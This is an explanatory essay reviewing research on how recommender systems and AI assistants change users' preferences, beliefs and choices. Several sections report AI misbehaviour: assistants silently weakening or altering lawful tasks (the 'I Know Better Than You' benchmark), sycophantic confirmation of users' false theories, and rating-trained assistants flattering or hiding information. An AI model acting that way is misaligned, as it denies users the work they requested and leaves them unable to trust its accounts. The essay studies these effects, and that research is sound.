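- A, the AI's possible actions.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability of each new world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action.
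- Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the reward for a step as judged by a person in cognitive state θ.

In Ana's case, θ is her current interest in diaries, the action is the app's choice of video, and the reward is her chance of clicking. Every diary the app shows her also changes how she will judge the next one.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In their example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would score the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total returns to zero after the second exposure and is positive from the third onward.

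Most people would say the AI shouldn't do this, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. For instance, Bob might be a patient who hates his first exercise class and then comes to love exercise. So we may not be able to work out the right objective from the numbers alone. Tracking Bob's preferences more closely wouldn't help, because the AI would know how they would change but not which of them should count.

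### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give an AI. The table applies each one to Ana, assuming that without the app she would never have seen a diary.

| Objective | What the AI aims for | Ana's feed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment scored by her preferences at that moment | Diaries | Rewards changing her if the new preferences score higher |
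| Final reward | Everything scored by her preferences at the end | Diaries | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Everything scored by her preferences at the start | Jazz | Can lock her in, or still change her |
| Natural shifts reward | Each moment scored by the preferences she would have had without the AI | Jazz | Can still change her, and gives up on improving her preferences |
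| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the AI | Jazz | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, scored by her current preferences | Jazz | Permits influence that pays at once, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | Everything scored by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose, and the AI may still change her |
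| ParetoUD | No worse than inaction by any preferences she could come to have | Depends on what counts as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Half of these objectives lead to jazz. That result is less reassuring than it may look, because a system following them would have kept the diaries from Ana, and the diaries could have shown her a kind of work she would love.

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences also works badly when the person would be better off losing them. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories and then loses interest, the AI will try to revive it. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's first opinions might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

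An AI can even change people while serving the preferences they started with. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he turns out to dislike, and then keeps him there. The example is also a problem for natural shifts reward, and for privileged reward if someone decides that his original ambition is the correct preference.

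Developers who train assistants on human ratings use something close to final reward, because raters judge an answer after they have read it. An assistant can earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice eats badly and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified at the start to know this would happen.

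Carroll and colleagues propose their own rule, ParetoUD, which permits influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. A policy must be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could come to have. If several policies pass, the AI must choose one that can't be improved according to one of these reward functions without becoming worse according to another. This rules out changing Bob, but it also rules out any policy that is worse than inaction according to even one set of preferences the AI could produce, however strange. Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to often recommend inaction in practice.

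The rule also needs a definition of inaction. If inaction means showing Ana nothing, both feeds are better than inaction by any of her possible preferences, so the rule can't choose between them. If inaction means showing her jazz, even one diary is worse than inaction by her initial preferences, so the app can never show her a diary.

Carroll and colleagues chose simple examples to make each objective fail, so the examples don't show how often this would happen in practice. The researchers also assume that the AI knows a person's preferences and how they will change. A real system would have to learn this, which makes the problem harder. Even so, the researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

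Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how an AI may change people while trying to improve their lives. One limit concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values. Another concerns how much the person would reject the whole course of events when looking back from the end. This second limit has the same weakness as final reward, because it wouldn't protect Ana, who likes the diaries by then.

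### Staying near a trusted baseline

In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to avoid deciding which changes are good. They suggest that developers predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. They train a model on past recommendations and choices to estimate what users will prefer next, then simulate the new recommender one step at a time, feeding each predicted choice back into the model.

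Developers compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful. A safe shift could be no change from a user's initial preferences, or the "natural" change that would happen if a recommender picked items at random. Developers estimate how much users would have valued the items they chose if their preferences had followed the safe shift instead. If that value is much lower than how much users valued the items at the time, the gap counts against the recommender. For example, Ana's diaries score 16.2 by her preferences at each moment but only 10 by her initial preferences, a gap of 6.2.

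Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose choices became more predictable as their tastes moved towards certain points. They trained some recommenders only for engagement and penalized others for moving users away from the two baselines. The table shows each recommender's average total score, measured against three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
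|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term planning without a penalty produced the most engagement and the worst scores by the users' initial preferences. Adding a penalty kept users much closer to both baselines. Engagement fell by about 30%, which the researchers call slight but a company might not accept. The penalty still worked when they trained the recommender on their model's predictions instead of the simulated users' true behavior. They warn that real people's preferences probably change in more complex ways.

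The harder problem is choosing the baseline. Carroll and colleagues would like to know how preferences would change if users could consider everything available and had full control over the process. Nobody can observe that, so they use random recommendations as an approximation.

But a random feed can change people too. If half of the app's videos were diaries, a random feed would show Ana about ten diaries in twenty rounds, and her chance of clicking on one would probably reach 0.9 anyway. Compared with that feed, the planning system would seem to have changed her little, but it would seem to have changed her a great deal if only one video in a hundred were a diary. The baseline therefore depends on what other people have uploaded.

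Without the app, the three doctors Ana has dinner with would still influence her. Using her life without the app as the baseline means counting her family's influence as natural and the app's as interference. If her parents had spent years discouraging her from music, an app that revived her interest would move her away from that baseline, and perhaps do her good. Her preferences from before anyone influenced her can't serve as the baseline either, because she had none about careers then.

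Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly find it difficult to tell natural changes in preferences from induced ones. A user who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons would get poor recommendations from a system that held her to her old preferences. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommenders can help people be their authentic selves as well as hinder them, so a change caused by a recommender isn't necessarily a loss.

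Ashton and Franklin object that safe shifts ignore what users want to become. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and a recommender that preserved this dislike would be no help. They suggest that a recommender could tell users how an item is likely to change their preferences and ask for consent before showing it, as film ratings warn viewers about content. But they concede that a system could first change what users want to become and then get their consent.

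Developers can therefore use distance from a baseline to detect that a recommender is changing people, but not to judge whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues use it in roughly this way, to flag recommenders that need a closer look.

### Recommendations that make themselves true

The app's developers might reply that Ana now enjoys her feed. This reply assumes that people are better off when their preferences are satisfied. Researchers often assume the same when they say that recommenders estimate users' preferences in order to recommend things that are good for them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) challenge this assumption in *Like It or Not*. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how preferences, choices and welfare are related, and that it relies on old economic theories that later work in behavioral science and philosophy has contradicted.

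Treating choices as evidence of welfare is especially risky when the recommender has influenced them. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025) call a prediction performative if it affects what it predicts. Some performative predictions are self-defeating, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers another way. Others are self-fulfilling, which *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines as bringing about their own truth. The article argues against assuming that such predictions are faultless just because they come true.

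Suppose the app predicts that Ana will soon click on nine diaries out of ten. It therefore shows her diaries, and after she has seen eight, the prediction is correct. Developers who check the app's accuracy will find no error to fix, even though the prediction would have been false if the app had shown her jazz instead.

Ana's satisfaction is weak evidence for the same reason. Another girl, Mia, might have clicked on nine diaries out of ten from the start. After twenty rounds, both girls would click equally often and might say they are equally happy with the app, even though Mia already liked diaries and the app led Ana to like them. If the app had shown Ana cooking videos instead, she might have grown to like those and been just as satisfied now. Her satisfaction shows that the diaries suit her present taste, but not that she is better off than she would have been with a different taste.

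It is still some evidence. Ana could have become bored, and many people never come to like what an app keeps showing them. She may also have had what Simonson calls an inherent preference, and discovered by watching the diaries that hospitals fascinate her. In that case, the app helped her learn something about herself, but her clicks would look the same as if it had changed what she wanted.

To find out more, developers would need evidence that the app's own recommendations hadn't shaped. They could ask users beforehand which tastes they would like to develop, or see what they choose after several months away from the app. They could also compare users randomly assigned to different feeds. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that performative systems give developers, companies and regulators new responsibilities. For a recommender,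 those would include finding out how it affects users' tastes, even when its predictions are accurate and nobody complains.

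## What recommenders and assistants do to users' wants

If an app keeps showing Ana medical students' video diaries, it could change her beliefs, her behavior or her wants. She might come to believe that medical school is more sociable than she had thought, watch more diaries, or want a medical career more than before. Any of these can happen without the others, since people often watch videos out of habit, and can learn that medical school is sociable without wanting to become doctors. Most experiments on real users study beliefs or behavior, because wants are harder to measure than opinions or clicks.

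### Random star ratings

In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), Adomavicius and colleagues asked college students how much they would pay for songs. Some songs came with a rating of one to five stars, which the students believed was a recommender's prediction of how much each of them would like the song. The researchers had assigned these ratings at random. According to the Carlson School of Management, where one of the researchers works, each extra star raised the price a student would pay by 10 to 15%. If that holds across the whole scale, students would pay at least 40% more for a song with five stars than for the same song with one.

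The three experiments had only 169 participants in total, but the students could listen to samples before naming a price, so they didn't have to rely on the star ratings. In an article that Low (2018) reposted, the researchers suggest that people who see a rating ask "Should I like this?" instead of "Do I like this?"

The experiments measured what students would pay for a song, which isn't quite the same as how much they wanted it. The stars may have changed students' beliefs about their own taste. They were presented as predictions of what each student would like, whereas the download counts in Music Lab showed what other people liked. A student who trusted a high rating had a reason to expect more enjoyment from the song and pay more for it. To find out whether the stars changed how much students liked the songs, researchers would have to see how often the students played them later.

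### Feeds and political opinions

Users of the social network X can see posts in chronological order or let an algorithm choose and rank them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023. The study had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Some had been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

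*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that people who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative in some of their opinions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to think that the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable.

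Switching the algorithm off had little effect, which Gauthier and colleagues attribute to the accounts users had followed while it was on. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media, and users responded by following conservative activists. They kept following these activists after the algorithm was off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their feeds.

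People's political priorities are close to wants, because they are what people would like the government to deal with first. But the feed may have changed these priorities by changing people's beliefs, such as how common they think crime is. The researchers found no effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen suggests that such identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift. It is also hard to tell whether users stayed interested in the activists, because people keep following an account until they take the trouble to unfollow it.

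Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no such effects. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* describes one by Guess and colleagues (2023), who found no significant effect on how people felt about their own party or the other one between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. But studies that only switch an algorithm off can't rule out that it had already shaped people's views, and switching it off on X also had little effect.

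The same article on divisive content reports that Twitter (now X) users felt better about their own political side and worse about the other after reading posts selected by the platform's algorithm than after reading posts from a chronological feed. The researchers asked about these feelings immediately after each post, so the effect may have faded by the next day. The experiments on feeds show that an algorithm can change some political opinions within weeks, but not that feeds generally do so or that they change what people want for their own lives.

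### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An assistant can influence people as they put their views into words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote on their own. The others used an assistant built on the language model GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set it to suggest arguments for social media in one group and against it in the other.

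People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good for society, and those whose assistant opposed it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Some of them were probably saving effort, since the effect was largest among those who finished fastest. But the effect also appeared among people who took four to six minutes, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions.

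Their opinions moved as well. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The unfavorable assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction. Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task. The answers differed slightly depending on which assistant people had used, even though the groups were random, so some participants may have remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one.

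Few people noticed that the suggestions were biased. Only 10% of those whose assistant agreed with them said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose assistant disagreed with them. Even in the latter group, more than half thought the suggestions were balanced. Most participants didn't think the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. Some of them may have been right, because about a quarter of the people with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions.

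*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2026) extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of its bias.

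According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed people's opinions more than reading a list of similar arguments did, so the effect probably didn't come only from new arguments. People may have come to believe the biased views partly because they had helped to write them. Something similar may have happened in the experiments on choice blindness, in which people came to prefer faces they wrongly believed they had chosen.

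The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised them. Warnings of this kind had protected people against misinformation in earlier research.

According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), writers who receive such suggestions may spend less time retrieving ideas from memory and more time judging and developing the ideas on the screen. This matters if people often construct their preferences from whatever comes to mind. Suppose Ana types "I want to be a doctor because" in her personal statement and stops to think. If the assistant offers "I want to help people", she only has to decide whether that sounds true, and it probably does. She may accept it without remembering how much she enjoyed working out what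 was wrong with a patient at the clinic.

The assistant could also misrepresent Ana's want without changing it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how help from a leading AI model distorts readers' impressions of writers and their views. For the study, 2,939 people wrote about their political opinions with and without that help. An admissions tutor who reads Ana's statement could similarly get the wrong idea about why she wants to study medicine, even if Ana knows why.

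The experiments with biased assistants measured what people wrote and what they then said they believed. An opinion about the death penalty is partly a want, because it concerns what the law should be. But Jakesch and colleagues asked about social media's effects on society, and didn't test whether people wanted to use it more or less afterwards. They also made their assistant as one-sided as they could, to find out what was possible, so ordinary assistants may have smaller effects.

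### Value judgments in Claude conversations

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for changes in people's values in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026). They say a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less authentic or their actions less true to their values. By values they mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences.

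On this definition, a value judgment is inauthentic if it doesn't fit the values of the person who makes it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would destroy a forest. The person knows the facts and cares about the forest, but in conversation with an assistant they come under pressure they don't notice and adopt the view that economic needs matter more. The researchers believe people have to discover their values for themselves, so an assistant could disempower someone even by replacing their judgment with a wiser one.

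Because a transcript rarely shows what a user's values are, the researchers measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For value judgments, this means how far users handed their moral judgments over to Claude. A user who regularly asks things like "tell me if I'm a good person" would count as a moderate case, and one who says "I only trust your ethical guidance" as a severe one. Another AI model did the rating, and on a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

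The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as users expressing regret or acting on a false belief. The table combines their figures with those in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
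| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

(Signs of distorted actions were slightly more common than severe potential because the researchers also looked for them in moderate cases.)

Severe cases were rare, but mild potential of each kind appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

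Some users sent messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, often to a partner, an ex or a relative, and regretted it. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (These quotations come from AI-written summaries, which reword what people said to protect their privacy.) These users had acted against their own wants, but they seem to have kept those wants, since they could tell that the message didn't fit. If a conversation had changed someone's values, they probably wouldn't have complained.

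The method is therefore poor at detecting changed values, and the absence of cases in the table is weak evidence that there were none. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point, comparing users whose values have changed to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realize it only years later. They also saw each conversation separately, so they missed anyone who regretted a decision but didn't tell Claude in that conversation.

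Sharma and colleagues may also have counted harmless conversations. Someone who asks whether a partner's behavior is abusive may be right to accept the answer, just as patients are often right to accept a doctor's advice. The researchers say that deferring to others is a problem only if it leads people away from their own values, but the researchers mostly couldn't observe whether it did.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received higher approval than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had made value judgments or taken actions that weren't true to their values. It stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, probably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

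A company that trained an assistant only to win approval could therefore reward it for taking over people's decisions, for the same reason that a recommender can get clicks by changing people's tastes. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common, so this kind of training may not worsen the problem, but it doesn't fix it.

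Among the conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or different people may have started rating conversations.

### Assistants as oracles

Cheng and colleagues studied people who ask an assistant to settle a personal question for them, which the researchers call using it as an oracle. They distinguish four tasks, each of which people can hand over or keep. The table lists questions Ana might ask.

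| Task | Using the assistant as an oracle | Keeping the judgment oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | "Is my mother disappointed in me?" | "What could my mother's silence mean?" |
| Judging right and wrong | "Is it selfish to choose music?" | "How do people think about duty to parents?" |
| Choosing what to do | "Should I study medicine or music?" | "How could I compare the two courses?" |
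| Expressing oneself | "Write my father a message about music school." | "Make my message to him shorter." |

In two public collections of conversations, people asked for an oracle-type answer in more than 90% of their questions about understanding people or judging right and wrong, and in about half of their questions about choosing and expressing. The researchers counted only explicit requests, so they left out people who described a problem hoping to hear what to do.

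Cheng and colleagues asked 52 Americans to upload their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among each person's subjective personal questions, the odds of an oracle question rose by roughly 35 to 40% a year. People increasingly asked the assistant to make decisions for them and interpret situations, and less often asked it to lay out their options. However, oracle questions stayed at about the same share of all messages, partly because people asked less often for help with personal writing.

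Before seeing the analysis, only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most common type of request. When an oracle type was among a donor's three most common, the donor ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other types. Some donors may have understood the types differently from how the AI model applied them, but 92% agreed afterwards that the analysis was accurate. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

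People overlook the influence of friends and neighbors in a similar way, but the donors only had to remember what they had typed. Some were unhappy with what they learned. Nineteen intended to use AI less as an oracle, and 23 said they used AI more than they wanted to, though 25 thought their use was about right. The donors were all regular users who already asked AI about personal matters, so their answers don't show how common this is among people in general.

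Cheng and colleagues measured what people asked, not what they did with the answers. Ana could use the assistant much as the law graduate used his coin. She could ask it to choose between medicine and music, feel dismayed when it picks medicine, and apply to music school.

### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In the Claude study, it was the most common way for a conversation to distort someone's beliefs. Users presented a theory, such as that their colleagues were conspiring against them. Claude confirmed it, and the users then built on it. Anthropic reports that its newer models are less sycophantic but that the problem remains.

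Sycophantic assistants may also encourage people to ask for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues analyzed an experiment in which 1,015 people talked regularly for three weeks with an assistant that affirmed them, one that challenged them or one that did neither. Oracle questions made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one, so flattery can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people ask for more verdicts whenever an assistant takes a side. The difference between the groups also didn't grow over the three weeks, though it should have if each flattering answer had made people more dependent.

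The evidence that sycophancy changes wants is weak, though one earlier experiment that Cheng and colleagues cite comes close to showing it. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic assistant became less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. Wanting to make up with a friend is an ordinary want. But the assistant may have changed it by persuading people that they were in the right, so someone who later learned the friend's side might want to apologize after all.

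Cheng and colleagues also trained four small models to leave more of the judgment to the user. When 198 people compared answers, they preferred the retrained models' answers 46% of the time. When asked which answer would help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the retrained models' answers 53% of the time, but the difference from 50% could be chance. People may like getting an answer even when they see some value in working it out for themselves.

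### Agents that choose for people

Assistants increasingly act as agents that buy, book and choose things for people. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested whether such agents make people's choices more conventional. A simple test described in Salon (2025) suggests they might. When researchers asked ChatGPT 100 times to recommend a Baskin-Robbins ice cream flavor, it named one of the two most popular flavors 96 times.

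In their first study, Matz and colleagues used the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans had followed, such as those of singers and newspapers. They repeatedly asked an AI agent to choose between two pages that the same person followed. A generic agent had no information about the person, while a personalized one had a profile based on the person's posts and some of the other pages they followed. Both agents' picks were slightly more popular than random picks from the same pairs. The personalized agent picked less popular pages than the generic one, but its choices covered a narrower range of topics.

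This study shows that an agent may serve some of a person's wants and neglect others. If Ana follows six pages about medicine and one about a little-known jazz pianist, a personalized agent will tend to overlook the pianist. The study doesn't show agents giving people things they didn't want, because the agents could choose only pages that people already followed.

In the second study, Matz and colleagues asked 348 people to pick at least ten items from lists of 150 films, books or podcasts, and had agents choose the same number from the same lists. The generic agent's choices were far more popular than people's own. The personalized agent, which had a summary of the person's past ChatGPT messages, chose less popular items than the person did, so agents don't always push people towards the mainstream. The personalized agent spread its choices across categories about as evenly as people did,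 but by a second measure, its choices were more similar to one another than people's were.

The personalized agents also mostly failed to reflect how people differ. People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from their agents. Agents that were given a person's earlier choices from the same list reflected these differences better, but their own choices were even less varied.

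One result suggests that people are harder to steer when they choose for themselves. Some participants saw the lists in random order, while others saw them in an order ChatGPT chose, either for people in general or for them in particular. The order barely affected how popular or varied their choices were. It may still have affected which items they picked, since someone can swap one little-known film for another without changing either measure.

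*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews research on a wider version of this worry, that AI will make people write and reason more alike. People could also come to want the same things, if they learn to like whatever their agents choose. Matz and colleagues didn't test this, because they compared agents' choices with people's and didn't follow anyone who had lived with an agent's choices.

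### Changed wants and reliance

The best evidence that these systems can change wants comes from politics. People's views on what the government should do shifted after several weeks with X's algorithm, or after a few minutes of writing with a biased assistant. The random star ratings changed what students would pay for songs, and sycophantic advice made people less willing to apologize. In each case, people may have changed their beliefs but not their underlying wants. If so, better information could undo much of the change.

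The studies of Claude and of oracle questions show that some people rely on an assistant to judge for them, often like it, and underestimate how much they do it. Matz and colleagues show what may happen to choices that people hand over completely. None of these studies shows that people's wants have changed.

Reliance could still affect Ana's wants in a way these studies would miss. She may not yet have a preference between medicine and music, and would normally form one by arguing with herself, trying things out and putting up with not knowing. If she asks the assistant to decide and does what it says, it hasn't changed her preference, because she had none. She might come to prefer the choice, or find in her second year that she still doesn't know what she wants.

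To find out, researchers could randomly assign undecided students to an assistant that gives verdicts or to one that only asks questions and lays out options. A year later, with no assistant present, they could check what the students want and how firmly they want it.

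## Deferring to what users say and do

Developers can't wait for such an experiment before deciding what their systems should follow. The simplest policy is to take users at their word. If Ana asks for help applying to medical school, the assistant helps her apply without finding out where her want came from. This treats her as entitled to decide about her own life, as Mill thought others should.

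Ana can also check whether the assistant has done what she asked. If she asks for a personal statement about medicine and gets one about science in general, she can see the mistake and complain. She couldn't check an assistant that served what she "really" wanted in the same way, because its developers could always reply that it understood what she wanted better than she had expressed it.

Assistants already depart from instructions without telling users. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave fifteen language models 145 lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms or a personnel policy, and counted how often they weakened or altered a request without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other thirteen models. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models on 65 of these changes, they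 admitted substituting their own judgment in about three quarters of cases. The admissions are weak evidence of why the models made the changes, since assistants tend to agree with users who press them. Some of the changes may have improved the documents, but users can't accept or reject changes they don't know about.

Taking people at their word also limits the power of the company that trains the model. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A friend who misjudges what Ana really wants misleads one person, but a model with hundreds of millions of users could push many of them in the same direction.

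### The case for watching what people do

Most people rarely answer a recommender's surveys or press its "Do not recommend" button, but every visit leaves a record of what they watched, skipped and shared. Behavior is also harder to fake than stated preferences. Ana can tell her grandfather in one sentence that she loves anatomy, but she would have to spend many evenings on anatomy videos for her viewing history to show the same. People can also be wrong about their own habits, like the chat users who couldn't name their most common type of request.

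Behavior is a poor guide to what people want when they act on impulse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host would probably be right to bring more.

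### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this example into a model of a user with two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current video. If the video appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long.

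The model has four main quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a video to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the deliberate self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The deliberate self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) videos and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each of these costs the deliberate self W. This gives two formulas:

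- Expected videos per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Expected benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose Ana values watching a jazz tutorial at 2 and practicing the piano for the same length of time at 1. The table shows what happens when the app's developers change her feed in two ways.

| Feed | p | q | Videos per visit | Benefit to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
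| Harder to stop watching | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

Both changes raise her viewing from five videos to eight. One cuts her benefit by more than half and the other increases it, but developers who only count videos can't tell which is which. If they keep making the original feed harder to stop watching, she will watch ten videos per visit by the time p reaches 5/6, and her benefit will have fallen to zero. Beyond that point she stops opening the app, and the developers see one of their most active users suddenly quit.

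Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes from misreading users' behavior. They also don't treat every appeal to impulse as bad. If videos that are harder to stop watching are also more enjoyable, the user's benefit can rise for a while before it falls.

They count the deliberate self's preferences as the user's actual ones. That is reasonable for potato chips, but less obvious for Ana. Her evenings of jazz may be a distraction from a plan she believes in. Or she may be repeating what her family thinks when she deliberates, and have found something she loves in the jazz that the model treats as an impulse. Nothing in the model shows which of her preferences came from other people.

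In the model, whether Ana comes back is better evidence of what she wants than how long she stays, because the length of her visit depends partly on impulse, while only her deliberate self decides whether to return. Some researchers have therefore built recommenders that learn from when users return. This evidence is still imperfect, because real people also open apps out of habit.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

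Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (2025). At the time of the study, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting how users would react, for example whether they would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

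The table compares the tweets the algorithm chose with the latest tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the algorithm's choices scored higher.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | 0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | 0.75 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | 0.24 |
| Users wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | 0.06 |
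| Users wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people said they wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the latest ones, but they wanted its political tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets, so users' behavior favored the algorithm more clearly than their stated preferences did.

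Milli and colleagues then worked out what a feed based on users' answers would have looked like. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's.

But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from showing people fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. This could leave users with a worse understanding of what their opponents think, though they might see nothing wrong with it because it is what they asked for.

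The researchers found a way to avoid much of this problem. Many tweets had the same score, so they tried breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. It also didn't overrule any users, because it only affected choices between tweets that their answers had scored equally.

Nobody used either of these feeds, and the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from. People might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if there had been more of them. Some participants may also have said they didn't want angry tweets because that answer sounded better.

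### What ratings capture and miss

Developers of AI assistants often rely on ratings, which are partly like what people say and partly like what they do. A rater chooses between two answers, but usually because somebody asked her to. Ratings capture qualities that people recognize more easily than they can describe, such as tact or clarity. For example, a user who couldn't write instructions for a good condolence letter can often tell which of two letters is better.

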